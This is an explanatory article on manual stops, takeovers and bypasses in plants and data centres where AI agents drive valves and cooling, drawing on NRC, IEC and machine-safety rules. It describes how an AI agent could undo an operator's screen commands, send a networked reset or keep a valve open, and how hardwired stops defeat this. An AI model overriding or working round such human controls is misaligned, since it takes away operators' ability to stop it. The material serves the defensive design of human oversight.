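# Manual overrides that automated controllers cannot block in critical facilities

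## What a manual override is and what it acts on

A manual override lets a person stop equipment that an automatic controller is running, take over its operation, or switch off one of its protections. Examples are the emergency stop button on a machine and the trip switch in a reactor control room. Interest in overrides has grown because the operators of data centres, chemical plants and laboratories have begun to connect AI agents to physical equipment. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions. Some agents use large language models. Others are much smaller programs that developers train for a single control task by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, often in a simulator, and receives a score for the results.

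### From the agent to the valve

Suppose an AI agent runs a heated tank in a chemical plant. It can send commands to open or shut the valve that lets steam into the tank's heating jacket. The pressure in the tank is climbing and the agent is holding the valve open, but the operator wants it shut.

The agent does not control the valve directly. Its command passes down a chain of equipment, which engineers usually describe with the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's devices and networks into levels. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, list these levels in their joint guidance on AI in industrial control. Level 0 contains the field devices, such as sensors and valves. Level 1 contains the local controllers, small industrial computers that each regulate one piece of the process. Level 2 is the supervisory system, which includes the operators' screens, and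 level 3 covers the whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

For the tank, the agent might run on a server at level 3. It writes "open" to the supervisory system, which passes the command to the local controller. The controller closes an output relay, and current flows to a solenoid, a small electrically operated air valve mounted on the steam valve. The solenoid admits compressed air, which pushes the steam valve open against a spring. A person can intervene at any of these points, but the parts that must still work afterwards depend heavily on which point they choose.

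| Where the person cuts in | What the person does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent | Switches the agent off, so that ordinary automation resumes | Everything below the agent, and the ordinary automation must itself command the valve to shut |
| The supervisory system | Puts the valve in manual mode on a screen and commands it to shut | Screen, network, controller, relay, solenoid and valve |
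| The local controller | Turns a switch on a panel beside the tank that feeds the controller | The controller's program, relay, solenoid and valve |
| The wire from relay to solenoid | Presses a button that breaks the circuit | The button's contacts, the solenoid, the spring and the valve |
| The pipe | Turns a handwheel, or shuts another valve by hand | The valve's moving parts, and a person able to reach them in time |

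Once the circuit is broken, no current reaches the solenoid, even if the agent keeps commanding "open" and the controller keeps its relay closed. If the operator instead enters a command from the screen, an agent that rewrites its outputs every few minutes may undo it unless the software locks the agent out. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a check of this kind, built for language-model agents on an air-handling plant. Every command from an agent passes through one piece of code, which tests, among other things, whether a person has written to the plant recently. The rule is sensible, but it is itself software and protects the operator only while it runs correctly.

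Intervening high in the chain has advantages too, because the operator can choose which equipment to stop. From the screen, an operator can shut the steam valve and keep the stirrer and cooling water running, whereas a hardwired button does only what it was designed to do. If the steam valve has jammed open, only another valve in the same pipe can stop the steam, wherever in the chain the operator intervenes.

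### Control and protection

The agent, the supervisory system and the local controller are all part of the tank's control system, the ordinary automation that keeps a process at its targets. Most control systems consist of loops, in which a controller compares a measurement, such as temperature, with a target (the setpoint) and adjusts a valve or motor to reduce the difference, called the error. The standard method, PID control, bases the adjustment on the size of the error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change.

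Some disturbances are too large or too sudden for the control system to handle, and others start with a fault in its own hardware or software. Plants therefore add a safety-instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and final elements used only to bring the process to a safe state. A final element is a device that acts on the physical process, such as a valve, a circuit breaker or a motor contactor. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a lecture text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives an example. A dedicated transmitter measures the pressure in a vessel, and the safety logic compares the reading with a threshold set above the ordinary alarm level. When the pressure exceeds that threshold, the logic switches a solenoid, often by removing a signal, and a shutdown valve closes.

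Fully independent safety systems would each have their own sensors, logic and valves, but in practice some share equipment. Lundteigen describes offshore platforms where the process shutdown system, which protects single units, shares a valve with the emergency shutdown system, which acts across the whole facility. Each system has its own solenoid on the valve, arranged so that the emergency system can still close the valve if the other solenoid fails. Some industries do not separate control from protection at all. In railway signalling and much machinery, the safety functions are part of normal operation because losing a normal function can be immediately dangerous.

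An interlock is a simpler device that prevents an action unless a stated condition holds. One on the tank might keep the steam valve shut until the stirrer is turning. Designers can build interlocks from mechanical keys, relays or program code, and the choice matters later.

A safe state is a condition of the equipment in which a given hazard cannot cause harm. It varies with the equipment and the hazard. Among Lundteigen's examples, an oil and gas facility should shut down, a chemical process must continue until a particular reaction is complete, a nuclear plant must keep its cooling water running, and an aircraft must fly on to an airport. For overpressure in the heated tank, the safe state of the steam valve is shut. If the tank also has a cooling-water valve, that valve's safe state is probably open.

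Engineers build the choice into the hardware. In the tank, current holds the solenoid in position, air holds the steam valve open, and a compressed spring pushes the other way. If the current stops for any reason, the air escapes and the spring shuts the valve. This arrangement is called de-energise-to-trip, a trip being an automatic or manual move to the safe state. A cut cable, a dead power supply and a pressed button all have the same effect, so the most likely faults lead towards safety. The drawback is more unwanted shutdowns, since a loose terminal will also stop the process. A device that needs power to do its protective work cannot fail towards safety in this way, so designers have to add batteries, stored hydraulic pressure or a second means of communication. Many stops are also latched, which means they stay in force until a person deliberately resets them, so restoring power does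 not by itself restart the equipment.

Engineers compare protections by their probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protection does not work when it is needed. The international standard IEC 61508 divides the range of probabilities into four safety integrity levels. According to the table Lundteigen reproduces, a level 1 function may fail between one time in ten and one time in a hundred, and a level 4 function between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred thousand. These figures apply to protections needed once a year or less. For protections needed more often, including the emergency stops on machines, the standard uses the number of dangerous failures per hour.

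If two protections fail independently, each one time in a hundred, they will fail together one time in ten thousand. A common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several protections at once, makes them fail together more often. For example, if a stop button and an automatic trip both run through a controller that hangs one time in a hundred, both will fail at least that often, however reliable the button is. For this reason, Norwegian offshore rules call for a manual shutdown from the control room that works without the programmable parts of the system.

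### Stop, takeover and bypass

People use the word "override" for three different acts, and much of the disagreement about automation and human control comes from running them together.

A manual stop is a human action that drives equipment to its safe state. At the tank, the operator presses the button that breaks the solenoid circuit. A manual takeover transfers control of the equipment from the automatic controller to a person. For example, the operator switches the steam valve to manual and heats the tank while watching the gauge. A bypass disables a protective function so that equipment can keep running or a technician can test it. For example, an operator convinced that the pressure transmitter is reading too high switches off the high-pressure trip and lets the agent continue.

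The manual stop moves the tank towards safety because it produces the same condition that the protective system would have. If the operator has misjudged the situation, the plant loses a batch and some hours of production, and everyone knows about the mistake within seconds. A designer can therefore make the stop quick, prominent and unconditional, at least where the safe state really is safe.

A bypass works in the opposite direction. It leaves the steam, the pressure and the tank wall as they were, but removes one of the protections against an accident. A mistaken bypass can also stay hidden for months, until the pressure rises and the trip doesn't act. Bypasses are still useful for work such as testing. Without one, a technician who tests a transmitter by feeding it a false high reading would shut down the plant each time. Norwegian rules on offshore barriers, as Lundteigen reports them,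 accept that protections will sometimes be out of service, but require that staff know which ones and that the operator compensate for them. CISA and ASD's ACSC list the bypassing of safety processes among the risks of putting AI into industrial control.

A takeover can help or harm, depending on whether the person runs the tank better than the agent did. That depends on training, working instruments and how fast the process moves. If the safety-instrumented system stays in service during the takeover, it protects against the operator's errors as it did against the agent's. If the operator only switches off the AI agent, ordinary automation takes over the equipment and the operator may only have to watch, so this is not quite a takeover.

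### Where AI controls equipment today

How much an override has to undo depends on how much authority the AI has. The automation company Yokogawa (2022) distinguishes three degrees of authority in its announcement *In a World First, Yokogawa and JSR Use AI to Autonomously Control a Chemical Plant*. The AI may propose target values to an operator, enter the target values itself, or set the control output, such as how far a valve opens.

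Data centre cooling has the longest record. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system that recommended cooling settings, which staff then applied by hand. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) reported that the AI had begun applying settings without staff. Every five minutes a program in the cloud read thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use and sent its choice to the site. Gamble and Gao described this as direct control, although the local control system checked each action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could leave AI mode at any time and return to the site's ordinary rules. Gamble and Gao gave average energy savings of around 30 percent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement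 learning because no public primary source confirms it.

Later systems of this type have mostly set targets. In a pilot that began in 2021, a learned controller at one of Meta's data centre regions set the target for supply airflow, and the building management system, the building's ordinary automation, did the rest. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports savings of 20 percent in fan energy and 4 percent in water, with a wider rollout under way. Cooling control has since become more critical with liquid-cooled AI chips, because thousands of them can go from idle to full power within seconds. In March, Phaidra (2026), which sells AI control for data centres, announced an agent that monitors the power draw of the racks and sends setpoints to the coolant distribution units before the heat reaches the coolant. By the company's own account,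 the agent cut temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 percent compared with well-tuned PID control in tests on live clusters. Phaidra and the cloud provider CoreWeave are extending it across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet.

Other deployments of the same year only advise staff. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) reports that Phaidra's second product, Prism, is going into Aligned's data centres as a read-only layer that spots irregularities and answers questions from staff. *How NVIDIA Uses AI Agents to Streamline AI Factory Operations* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a group of agents that trace faults in NVIDIA's own computing clusters and recommend remedies. Engineers review the evidence before they act. These agents deal with computers and networks, not cooling.

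Vendors are nevertheless building systems that could give AI agents more authority. *Manage Liquid-Cooled AI Factories with NVIDIA Mission Control* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes cluster software that responds to a coolant leak by stopping workloads, isolating machines and working through the building management system to control power circuits and cooling valves. These responses follow preset policies and involve no AI agent, but an agent with access to the software could inherit its control over the building's valves and breakers. Honeywell goes further in its marketing. *AI platform for facility operations* (Climate Control News, 2026) reports that the company's new platform has agents that autonomously coordinate actions across existing building systems, and that a pilot is running at an NVIDIA campus.

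Research prototypes act lower in the control chain than most commercial products do. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to choose the position of chilled-water valves in hotels, with fixed code that limits each change to ten percentage points. The agent would drive equipment if the hotels switched it on, but so far it runs only in shadow mode on 104 units, logging commands that the building never executes. *From Data to Valves* states plainly that this does not yet show any effect on comfort or energy use in a real building. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments lags behind the algorithms across the field, and *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes learned control in production-scale data centres as being at an early stage.

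AI already moves valves in chemical plants. Between 17 January and 21 February 2022, a reinforcement-learning controller from Yokogawa ran part of a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling, for 840 consecutive hours at a plant of the Japanese chemical company JSR. PID control had never managed this task. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, reports that operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Before the AI took over, they spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering the accepted ones by hand.

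The plant, now part of ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller in March 2023, and by 2026 it had been in use for more than four years. The controller operates equipment directly by setting the valve openings. It works within rule-based limits, the plant's alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can stop it and return to conventional control. ENEOS says the plant uses about 40 percent less steam with the controller than it did under manual operation. These figures come from the supplier and its customer, but four years of routine production suggest that the controller is more than a demonstration.

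The largest step since then was at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In October 2025, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News) reported the companies' announcement that several coordinated agents were directly controlling acid gas removal there. This process uses a chemical solvent to strip carbon dioxide and highly poisonous hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant and brought them into service in three phases. It connected them through its existing control system, so the plant's safety functions still applied. The companies reported that the plant used 10 to 15 percent less solvent and steam and that operators intervened far less often, but a detailed evaluation was still in progress.

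Fadhili and ENEOS are not typical of industry. In July, control specialists Krans and Idzikowski (2026) judged in *Agentic AI in OT* that most industrial agents still monitor equipment, flag anomalies and leave the decisions to a person.

In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the next experiment and robotic instruments carry it out. The software sets the quantities, the temperatures and the order of the steps, which pumps, heaters and robot arms then follow. These laboratories handle much less material than a gas plant, but the hazard can change with every experiment, which makes it harder to choose one safe state in advance.

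Joo and Kim's plant is a research facility, though not an autonomous laboratory, where language-model agents have changed settings on live equipment. It supplies very dry air to a test chamber, and several research groups use it every day. The agents brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 live runs. They only set targets, and a conventional industrial controller ran the machinery. Their code path limited which settings they could change, by how much and how often.

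In the cases above, the AI that drives valves in routine production is a narrow controller that engineers trained for one process, while language models give advice or, under checks, set targets. This division matches advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC, which place language models mainly on business networks and say these models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. The division may not last, because suppliers are quickly connecting agents to building and plant systems.

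Engineers and regulators have four main approaches to keeping people in final control of such equipment. The first is a stop that bypasses all software, and the second is automation that can refuse an operator's dangerous commands. The third is a stop that shuts off only the AI and leaves ordinary automation running, and the fourth is the ability to run the whole facility by hand. Supporters of these approaches disagree about whether stopping is safe, whether the override is really independent of the system it overrides, and whether an AI agent differs in any important way from a faulty controller.

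## The case for a stop that passes through no software

Engineers who design protection for nuclear reactors and chemical plants have long held that a person must be able to stop the equipment by a path that shares almost nothing with the automatic system. They accept that computers usually work well, but argue that nobody can predict every way a complex digital system might fail, so nobody can guarantee that a stop command will get through one.

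### What testing cannot reach

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out the argument in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guidance its staff use to review digital protection systems. The staff write that, apart from a few simple designs, such systems "cannot be fully tested" and engineers cannot know all their failure mechanisms.

An applicant may still try to rule out hidden design faults by testing alone, but the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the program and every change between operating modes. Few systems could meet these conditions. A small controller that reads 20 on/off signals has 2²⁰ input combinations, about a million, which a rig running a million tests a second could finish in about a second. But there are 2⁶⁰ sequences of just three successive combinations, and testing them all on the same rig would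 take more than 36,000 years. Real controllers also read continuous quantities such as pressure, and they run for years. A technician can check both states of a stop button's contact, open and closed, in a few seconds.

Extra copies of the controller do little to help. A reactor's protection system has several divisions, which are redundant sets of equipment. If they all run the same software, a hidden fault can become a common-cause failure. NRC staff see the same danger where divisions share a design, or where connections between systems create dependencies that nobody noticed. They add that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are.

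The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2022), an expert panel that advises the NRC, noted in its letter *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* that a processor can lock up silently, or a program can fail to complete all its safety functions within one timing cycle. The committee's main defence against such faults was a sound overall design, with independent divisions and predictable processing. It called a manual backup that does not depend on software an additional important principle, so even supporters of such a backup see it as one layer among several.

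### The American nuclear rule

The rule begins with IEEE Std 279-1971, a standard that US regulations required reactor protection systems to meet and that still applies to many older plants. Section 4.17 requires that an operator be able to start each protective action at the system level, so that one command trips the reactor or seals the containment without the operator having to move rods or valves one by one. No single failure may prevent the protective action, and manual initiation must depend on a minimum of equipment.

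These requirements can conflict. Some people argued that separate switches for each component would satisfy the standard, since each switch needs very little equipment. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, disagreed. An operator working through individual switches would also have to start the supporting systems, check valve positions and do everything in the right order. In Regulatory Guide 1.62, the AEC (1973) described an acceptable design in six positions:

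1. The operator can start each protective action at the system level, whether or not there are also switches for single components.
2. The manual command does everything the automatic one does, including starting supporting systems, positioning valves and applying the required sequence and interlocks.
3. The switches are in the control room, where the operator can reach them easily.
4. Manual and automatic initiation have as little equipment in common as possible, preferably only the final actuation devices and the equipment they drive.
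5. Manual initiation depends on a minimum of equipment, as far as the other positions allow.
6. Once the operator has started the action, it goes to completion.

The limit on common equipment allowed sequencing and interlocks to serve both the manual and automatic paths if the control room also had switches for individual components. Even then, no single failure in the manual, automatic or common parts could be allowed to prevent the protective action. The completion requirement guards against a stop that halts partway, because a containment with only half its isolation valves shut still leaks.

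This separation was fairly easy with wires and relays but became harder with computers. In April 1993 NRC staff proposed that the main control room have displays and controls independent of the safety computer and diverse from it, meaning different enough that one fault was unlikely to affect both. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recounts that the staff wanted this equipment to be safety-grade, the highest quality class, and hardwired at the lowest level of the computer system. In July the commissioners who head the agency accepted the principle but deleted "safety-grade", because another part of the same policy allowed lower-grade equipment to serve as a backup. They kept the hardwiring only as general guidance, to apply case by case.

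By 2009, designers of new reactors were sending the operator's manual command through the same digital equipment as the automatic trip. NRC staff revising Regulatory Guide 1.62 could find no written reason for the original limit on common equipment. They surmised that its purpose had been diversity, which the 1993 policy now covered, so they proposed to drop the limit and instead require that a diverse manual control connect downstream of the digital system's outputs. The discussion appears in the transcript *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems Subcommittee* (NRC, 2009).

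Charles Brown, the subcommittee's chairman, thought the old limit made sense. He argued that anyone worried about failures in the automatic equipment would not want the manual command to travel through it. He compared a downstream connection to a switch directly in the power lines, which shuts the plant down and needs nothing else to work. The staff's proposal also replaced system-level switches with one for each division. This requires more wiring and more actions by the operator, but one broken switch can no longer block everything.

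Under this scheme a plant can have one manual trip that is safety-grade but may run through the software, and a second that avoids the software but may be of lower grade. The staff also allowed a single control that met both sets of requirements. That seems better, because an operator in an emergency should not have to remember which button still works.

The NRC revised its wider policy in 2023. *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* lets an applicant use risk analysis to show that a common-cause failure is too minor to need a diverse backup. The staff's 2024 guidance limits the increase in core damage frequency to one in a million per year, and the increase in the frequency of large early releases of radioactivity to one in ten million per year. The policy still requires independent control-room displays and controls for manual actuation, but an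 applicant may now propose a different approach if the plant's design has a "commensurate level of safety".

Before the revision, the advisory committee worried that readers would think the shorter wording meant the 1993 guidance on hardwiring no longer applied. NRC staff confirmed that it still did. Yet under the 2024 guidance, the independent displays and controls do not have to be safety-grade or hardwired, so a second computer of a sufficiently different design could meet the rule. The NRC requires the manual path to be independent of the software that might fail, which is less strict than excluding all software from that path.

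### What NRC reviewers check

*Branch Technical Position 7-19* gives reviewers six criteria for the manual controls. The right-hand column of the table gives an example of a failing design for each criterion.

| Criterion | A design that would fail |
|---|---|
| (a) A human-factors evaluation shows that the manual action is feasible and reliable | A switch that takes longer to reach than the accident takes to develop |
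| (b) The control room has at least the displays and controls needed to start the critical safety functions and follow their effects | A button with no trustworthy gauge beside it |
| (c) Approved procedures prescribe the action, and operators train for it | A switch that nobody on shift has ever practised using |
| (d) The controls are in the main control room and act on a whole system or division, including at least one division that is in service | A backup wired only to a division that is out for repair |
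| (e) Any equipment below safety grade is good and reliable enough for the conditions of the event | A relay that fails in the heat of the accident |
| (f) The displays and controls are independent of the digital system, diverse from it, and unaffected by its common-cause failures | A button whose signal goes into the computer it is meant to back up |

For criterion (f), NRC staff give the example of a manual control that connects to the safety equipment downstream of anything the digital fault could affect. An applicant who proposes a different approach generally still has to meet criteria (a), (c), (e) and (f), and has flexibility mainly in where the controls are and how many there are.

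The displays matter as much as the buttons. In another of the staff's examples, a fault starts only one division of the emergency cooling system, but the display shows that the whole system has started. Operators may take longer to recognise and correct this than if no start signal had gone out. In the heated tank, an operator who reads the pressure only on the AI agent's screen may see no reason to press the button. An inexpensive gauge with its own connection to the vessel solves that problem.

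The document is guidance for NRC staff, and applicants do not have to comply with it. But applicants must identify where their design departs from the wider review plan and explain how it still meets the regulations.

### Process plants and machines

Chemical plants follow IEC 61511, an international standard for safety-instrumented systems. Its first edition (IEC, 2003) required a manual means, such as an emergency stop button, of operating the final elements independently of the logic solver, the part of the system that processes sensor readings and triggers a response. The 2016 edition keeps the requirement.

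In both editions, the rule applies unless the plant's safety requirements specification directs otherwise. Each project writes its own specification, so its engineers can waive the independent button. Some plants have to shut down in sequence, for example by stopping the feed first and the stirrer later, and a button that cuts one circuit cannot do that. In such cases, the standard's companion guidelines, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008), allow the emergency stop to go through a programmable logic solver if the team that assessed the hazards finds this necessary and appropriate.

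Kenexis' *Manual Shutdown in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)*, a webinar from a process-safety consultancy, covers commands from an operator's screen, buttons wired to the safety system's inputs, and switches that disconnect power from the final elements. Only the switches still work when the logic solver has failed. Some screen commands run through the ordinary control system. Unless that system meets the safety standards, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 lets designers claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from it, so they must assume that it fails at least one time in ten.

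The 2003 standard allows designers to choose certain programmable logic solvers for safety integrity level 2 based on past use, but only after a formal assessment. The assessment must show, among other things, that the system uses no artificial intelligence and does not reconfigure itself while running. This restriction covers the safety logic, so it does not stop a plant from putting an AI agent in charge of ordinary control.

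The main standards for machines are ISO 13850, on emergency stops, and IEC 60204-1, on electrical equipment. ISO 13850 requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and to take priority over every other function. IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop by what happens to the power.

| Stop category | What happens to the power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The stop cuts it immediately | A contactor opens and a fan coasts to rest |
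| 1 | It stays on while the machine brakes, then goes off | A drive slows a centrifuge, then a contactor opens |
| 2 | It stays on during and after the stop | A robot arm halts and its motors hold it in place |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1. After a category 2 stop, the motors still have power, so a faulty controller could set them moving again. A category 1 stop relies on the drive for braking, so designers often add a separate timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, even if the drive has not responded. The simplest emergency stop is the main power switch. Atlas Copco's *Emergency Stop Button*, a manufacturer's help page, cites IEC 60204-1 as allowing this if the switch is of a suitable type and easy to reach. A switch used this way must be red on a yellow background.

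After a stop, the equipment must stay stopped. Emergency stop buttons latch mechanically when pressed. The IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), the latest edition of the standard for these devices, revises the test of the latch. Releasing the emergency stop button must not restart the machine. Where the risk assessment calls for a manual reset, machine-safety rules require it to be a separate, deliberate action that does not itself cause movement. The reset takes effect only when the person lets go of the reset button, so a button jammed in the pressed position cannot reset the machine. The reset button should also be outside the danger zone, in a place with a clear view of the zone.

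IEC 61511 requires the process to stay in its safe state until someone starts a reset, unless the plant's specification directs otherwise. According to the companion guidelines, some plants use electronic reset switches and others use solenoids with latching handles. The difference matters more once an AI agent is connected to the plant, because the agent might be able to send an electronic reset if it is also available over the network, whereas a person has to walk to the valve to move a latching handle.

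### A stop circuit, wire by wire

On the heated tank, the stop button is wired so that software cannot block it. A wire runs from a 24-volt supply through the stop button's contact, then the controller's relay contact, then the coil of the steam valve's solenoid, and back to the supply. The two contacts are in series, so current flows only when both are closed.

Let B be 1 when the button's contact is closed, which is its normal state, and 0 when someone has pressed the button. Let C be 1 when the controller commands the valve to open and 0 when it does not. The solenoid has current when

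S = B × C

equals 1. With a coil resistance of 60 ohms, that current is 24 ÷ 60 = 0.4 amperes. When the operator presses the button, B becomes 0, and 0 × C is 0 for either value of C. The solenoid releases and the steam valve shuts, as it does on any loss of current. The AI agent, the network and the controller's program can change C, but none of them can change B.

Suppose the installer instead connects the same button to one of the controller's inputs. The circuit then contains only the relay contact, so S = C, and the program sets C after reading the button. This button looks identical to the first from the front of the panel, but pressing it does nothing if the program has frozen with C at 1.

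The series circuit works only if no current can reach the coil by another route. Many controller output cards supply the 24 volts themselves, so the button has to go between the card and the coil. If it interrupts some other feed, the card still powers the coil and the valve stays open. This placement applies the NRC's advice on connecting downstream to a single valve. A damaged cable could also bring 24 volts onto the wire beyond the button. A button with two contacts, one on each side of the coil, guards against this because stray voltage on one side still has no return path. Contacts can also weld shut, so emergency stop buttons force them apart mechanically instead of relying on a spring.

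Many steam valves can stand at any position between open and shut. On these a device called a positioner regulates the air to the actuator according to the controller's signal. Where the control system and the safety-instrumented system share such a valve, the IEC guidelines recommend a solenoid valve between the positioner and the actuator. When this solenoid loses power, it removes the actuator's air supply whatever the positioner is doing. The stop button's contact then goes in series with the output of the safety-instrumented system. If T is 1 while that system permits operation and 0 when it trips, then

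S = B × T

and the controller's command is not in the equation at all. The controller can still shut the valve, but it cannot hold it open after a trip or a press of the button.

A rough calculation shows how much of a weak point the valve remains. Suppose the pressure sensor, the safety logic and the valve each fail on one demand in 200, and the operator and the button together fail one time in ten, mostly because the operator notices too late. Assume these failures are independent.

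| Arrangement | Chance that the steam stays on |
|---|---|
| Automatic trip only | 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.015, or 1 in 67 |
| Button wired through the safety logic | 0.005 + 0.005 + (0.005 × 0.1) = 0.0105, or 1 in 95 |
| Button wired directly to the solenoid | 0.005 + (0.01 × 0.1) = 0.006, or 1 in 167 |

With these figures, direct wiring doubles the share of failures that the button removes, from 30 percent to 60 percent. Most of the remaining risk comes from the valve, which wiring cannot fix. A second valve would then help more, and the IEC guidelines suggest combining different kinds of shutdown, such as stopping both the product stream and the steam.

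All this assumes that shutting off the steam is safe, and the button gives the operator no way to reduce the steam gradually.

### Cost, programmable stops and the EPR

The nuclear industry's main objection applies to diverse backup systems in general. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure in High Safety-Significant Safety-Related Digital I&C* (2023) argues that such systems protect against some causes of common failure but not others. For example, if engineers specify the wrong trip pressure, a second system built to the same specification will trip at the same wrong pressure. It also argues that the extra equipment makes the plant more complex, raises running costs and diverts resources from work that matters more for safety. The institute, the industry's trade association, accepts that diversity is useful but wants an engineering analysis to justify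 it.

The institute cites a tenfold average drop in the core damage frequency of US plants between 1992 and 2020 as evidence that focusing on the largest risks improves safety. That drop reflects many changes, so it cannot show what happens when a plant leaves out a particular backup.

A second system that can command the same valve does add complexity, because engineers must decide which system takes priority, and NRC reviewers check those arrangements. But this objection applies mainly to a second automatic system, which needs its own logic and can shut the plant down by mistake. A button in series with a solenoid adds little more than a contact and some cable. The NRC made a similar distinction in 2023, when it gave applicants a way to avoid diverse automatic actuation but kept independent manual controls as the normal requirement.

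NRC staff mention another inexpensive device, a watchdog timer that does not depend on the digital system's software. That software has to signal the timer regularly, and if the signals stop, the timer puts the equipment into its safe state. The timer can detect a frozen controller much faster than a person could. It would not detect a bad decision by an AI agent that is running normally, so it cannot replace the button.

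Many machine builders already run emergency stops through programmable safety controllers, which also challenges the no-software view. Older editions of IEC 60204-1 required a category 0 emergency stop to use hardwired electromechanical parts. Since the mid-2000s the standard has also accepted electronic systems designed for safety. In Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, the emergency stop is a block of program code in a safety controller. Engineers can configure the code to prevent a restart after the controller powers up or after someone releases the button.

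A safety controller can stop one robot and leave its neighbours running, detect a broken wire and record who pressed what. It is much simpler than a general-purpose computer, and suppliers test it for this one purpose. Such a controller is probably good enough for a packaging machine, where the operator's own delay is likely to cause more failures than the controller. But its restart behaviour is a setting that someone can get wrong, and when two processors run the same program, an error in it affects both. Engineers become less comfortable with this design as the possible accident gets worse.

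British regulators faced that question with the EPR, a large French-designed reactor whose operators would work mainly from computer screens. In April 2009 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sent the designers, EDF and AREVA, a letter titled *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002*, which formally questioned whether the control and instrumentation design was adequate. The resulting dispute could have kept the reactor out of Britain.

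World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* lists some of HSE's concerns about the design: the most important safety systems had complicated connections to less important control systems, and the computerised displays and controls had no simple, hardwired backup of the highest safety class. In the ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009), the British, French and Finnish regulators said they had all raised broadly similar issues.

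EDF and AREVA proposed four changes, which HSE called a basis for continuing the assessment. They would add a backup system without computers and provide displays and manual controls of the highest safety class. The protection system would send data to lower-class systems but receive none back over those links. The companies also agreed to claim lower reliability for the computer-based systems, so that the safety case would depend less on software that nobody could test completely.

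HSE closed the issue in November 2010, with some actions still outstanding, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *EPR clears UK I&C regulatory issue*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, then an agency of HSE, later confirmed that the changes had addressed its significant concerns about the architecture. In the design it accepted, the non-computerised system is Class 2, one class below the main protection system. The NRC's commissioners had made much the same compromise in 1993, when they allowed a lower-grade backup as long as a fault that disabled the main system was unlikely to disable the backup too.

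## The case for automation that can refuse an operator

The hardwired stop protects people against a computer that does not respond to their commands. Many safety engineers worry at least as much about the opposite failure, in which a person defeats an automatic protection that is working correctly. They want some protections to stay in force even when an operator tries to override them.

Supporters of such automation point out that engineers choose the threshold for an automatic trip months or years in advance, when they have time to do calculations and colleagues to check the result. An operator in an emergency may have a few minutes, dozens of alarms and an incomplete picture of the plant. The operator also has a reason to keep the process running, since a shutdown costs money and the operator may be blamed for it. The trip only compares a measurement with the threshold, so if both are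 right, it acts correctly even when nobody understands what has gone wrong. Supporters would therefore let the automatic protection prevail until people have had time to find out what is happening.

### Three protections that were right

At Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve stuck open, but control room instruments indicated that it had closed. As the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains, the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam.

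Emergency pumps started automatically and forced more water into the circuit. The operators had no instrument for the water level in the reactor vessel, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the circuit. Because that level was high, they concluded that water covered the core, and they cut back the emergency flow to keep the pressuriser from filling completely. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The water level in the vessel fell, and part of the core melted.

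The NRC reports no detectable health effects. The roughly two million people living nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. But the reactor never ran again, and removing its fuel took until 1990. Neither the operators nor the automatic system had detected the stuck valve. The system started the pumps because the pressure was low, and in this accident low pressure was a better guide than a high level in the pressuriser.

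The second accident happened at the Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, which made PVC from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical. After each batch, an operator washed out the empty reactor and drained the water through a valve at the bottom. Opening that valve on a working reactor could release vinyl chloride into the building, so an interlock held it shut whenever the reactor pressure was above 10 psi (about 0.7 bar).

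On the night of 23 April 2004, an operator was cleaning reactor D306. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) concludes that he probably went by mistake to D310, which occupied the same position in another group of reactors and held a batch at about 70 psi. Its bottom valve would not open. The people who could check the reactor's pressure were upstairs, and operators on the lower level did not normally carry radios. He apparently decided that the valve was faulty, disconnected its air lines and attached an emergency air hose that opened it directly.

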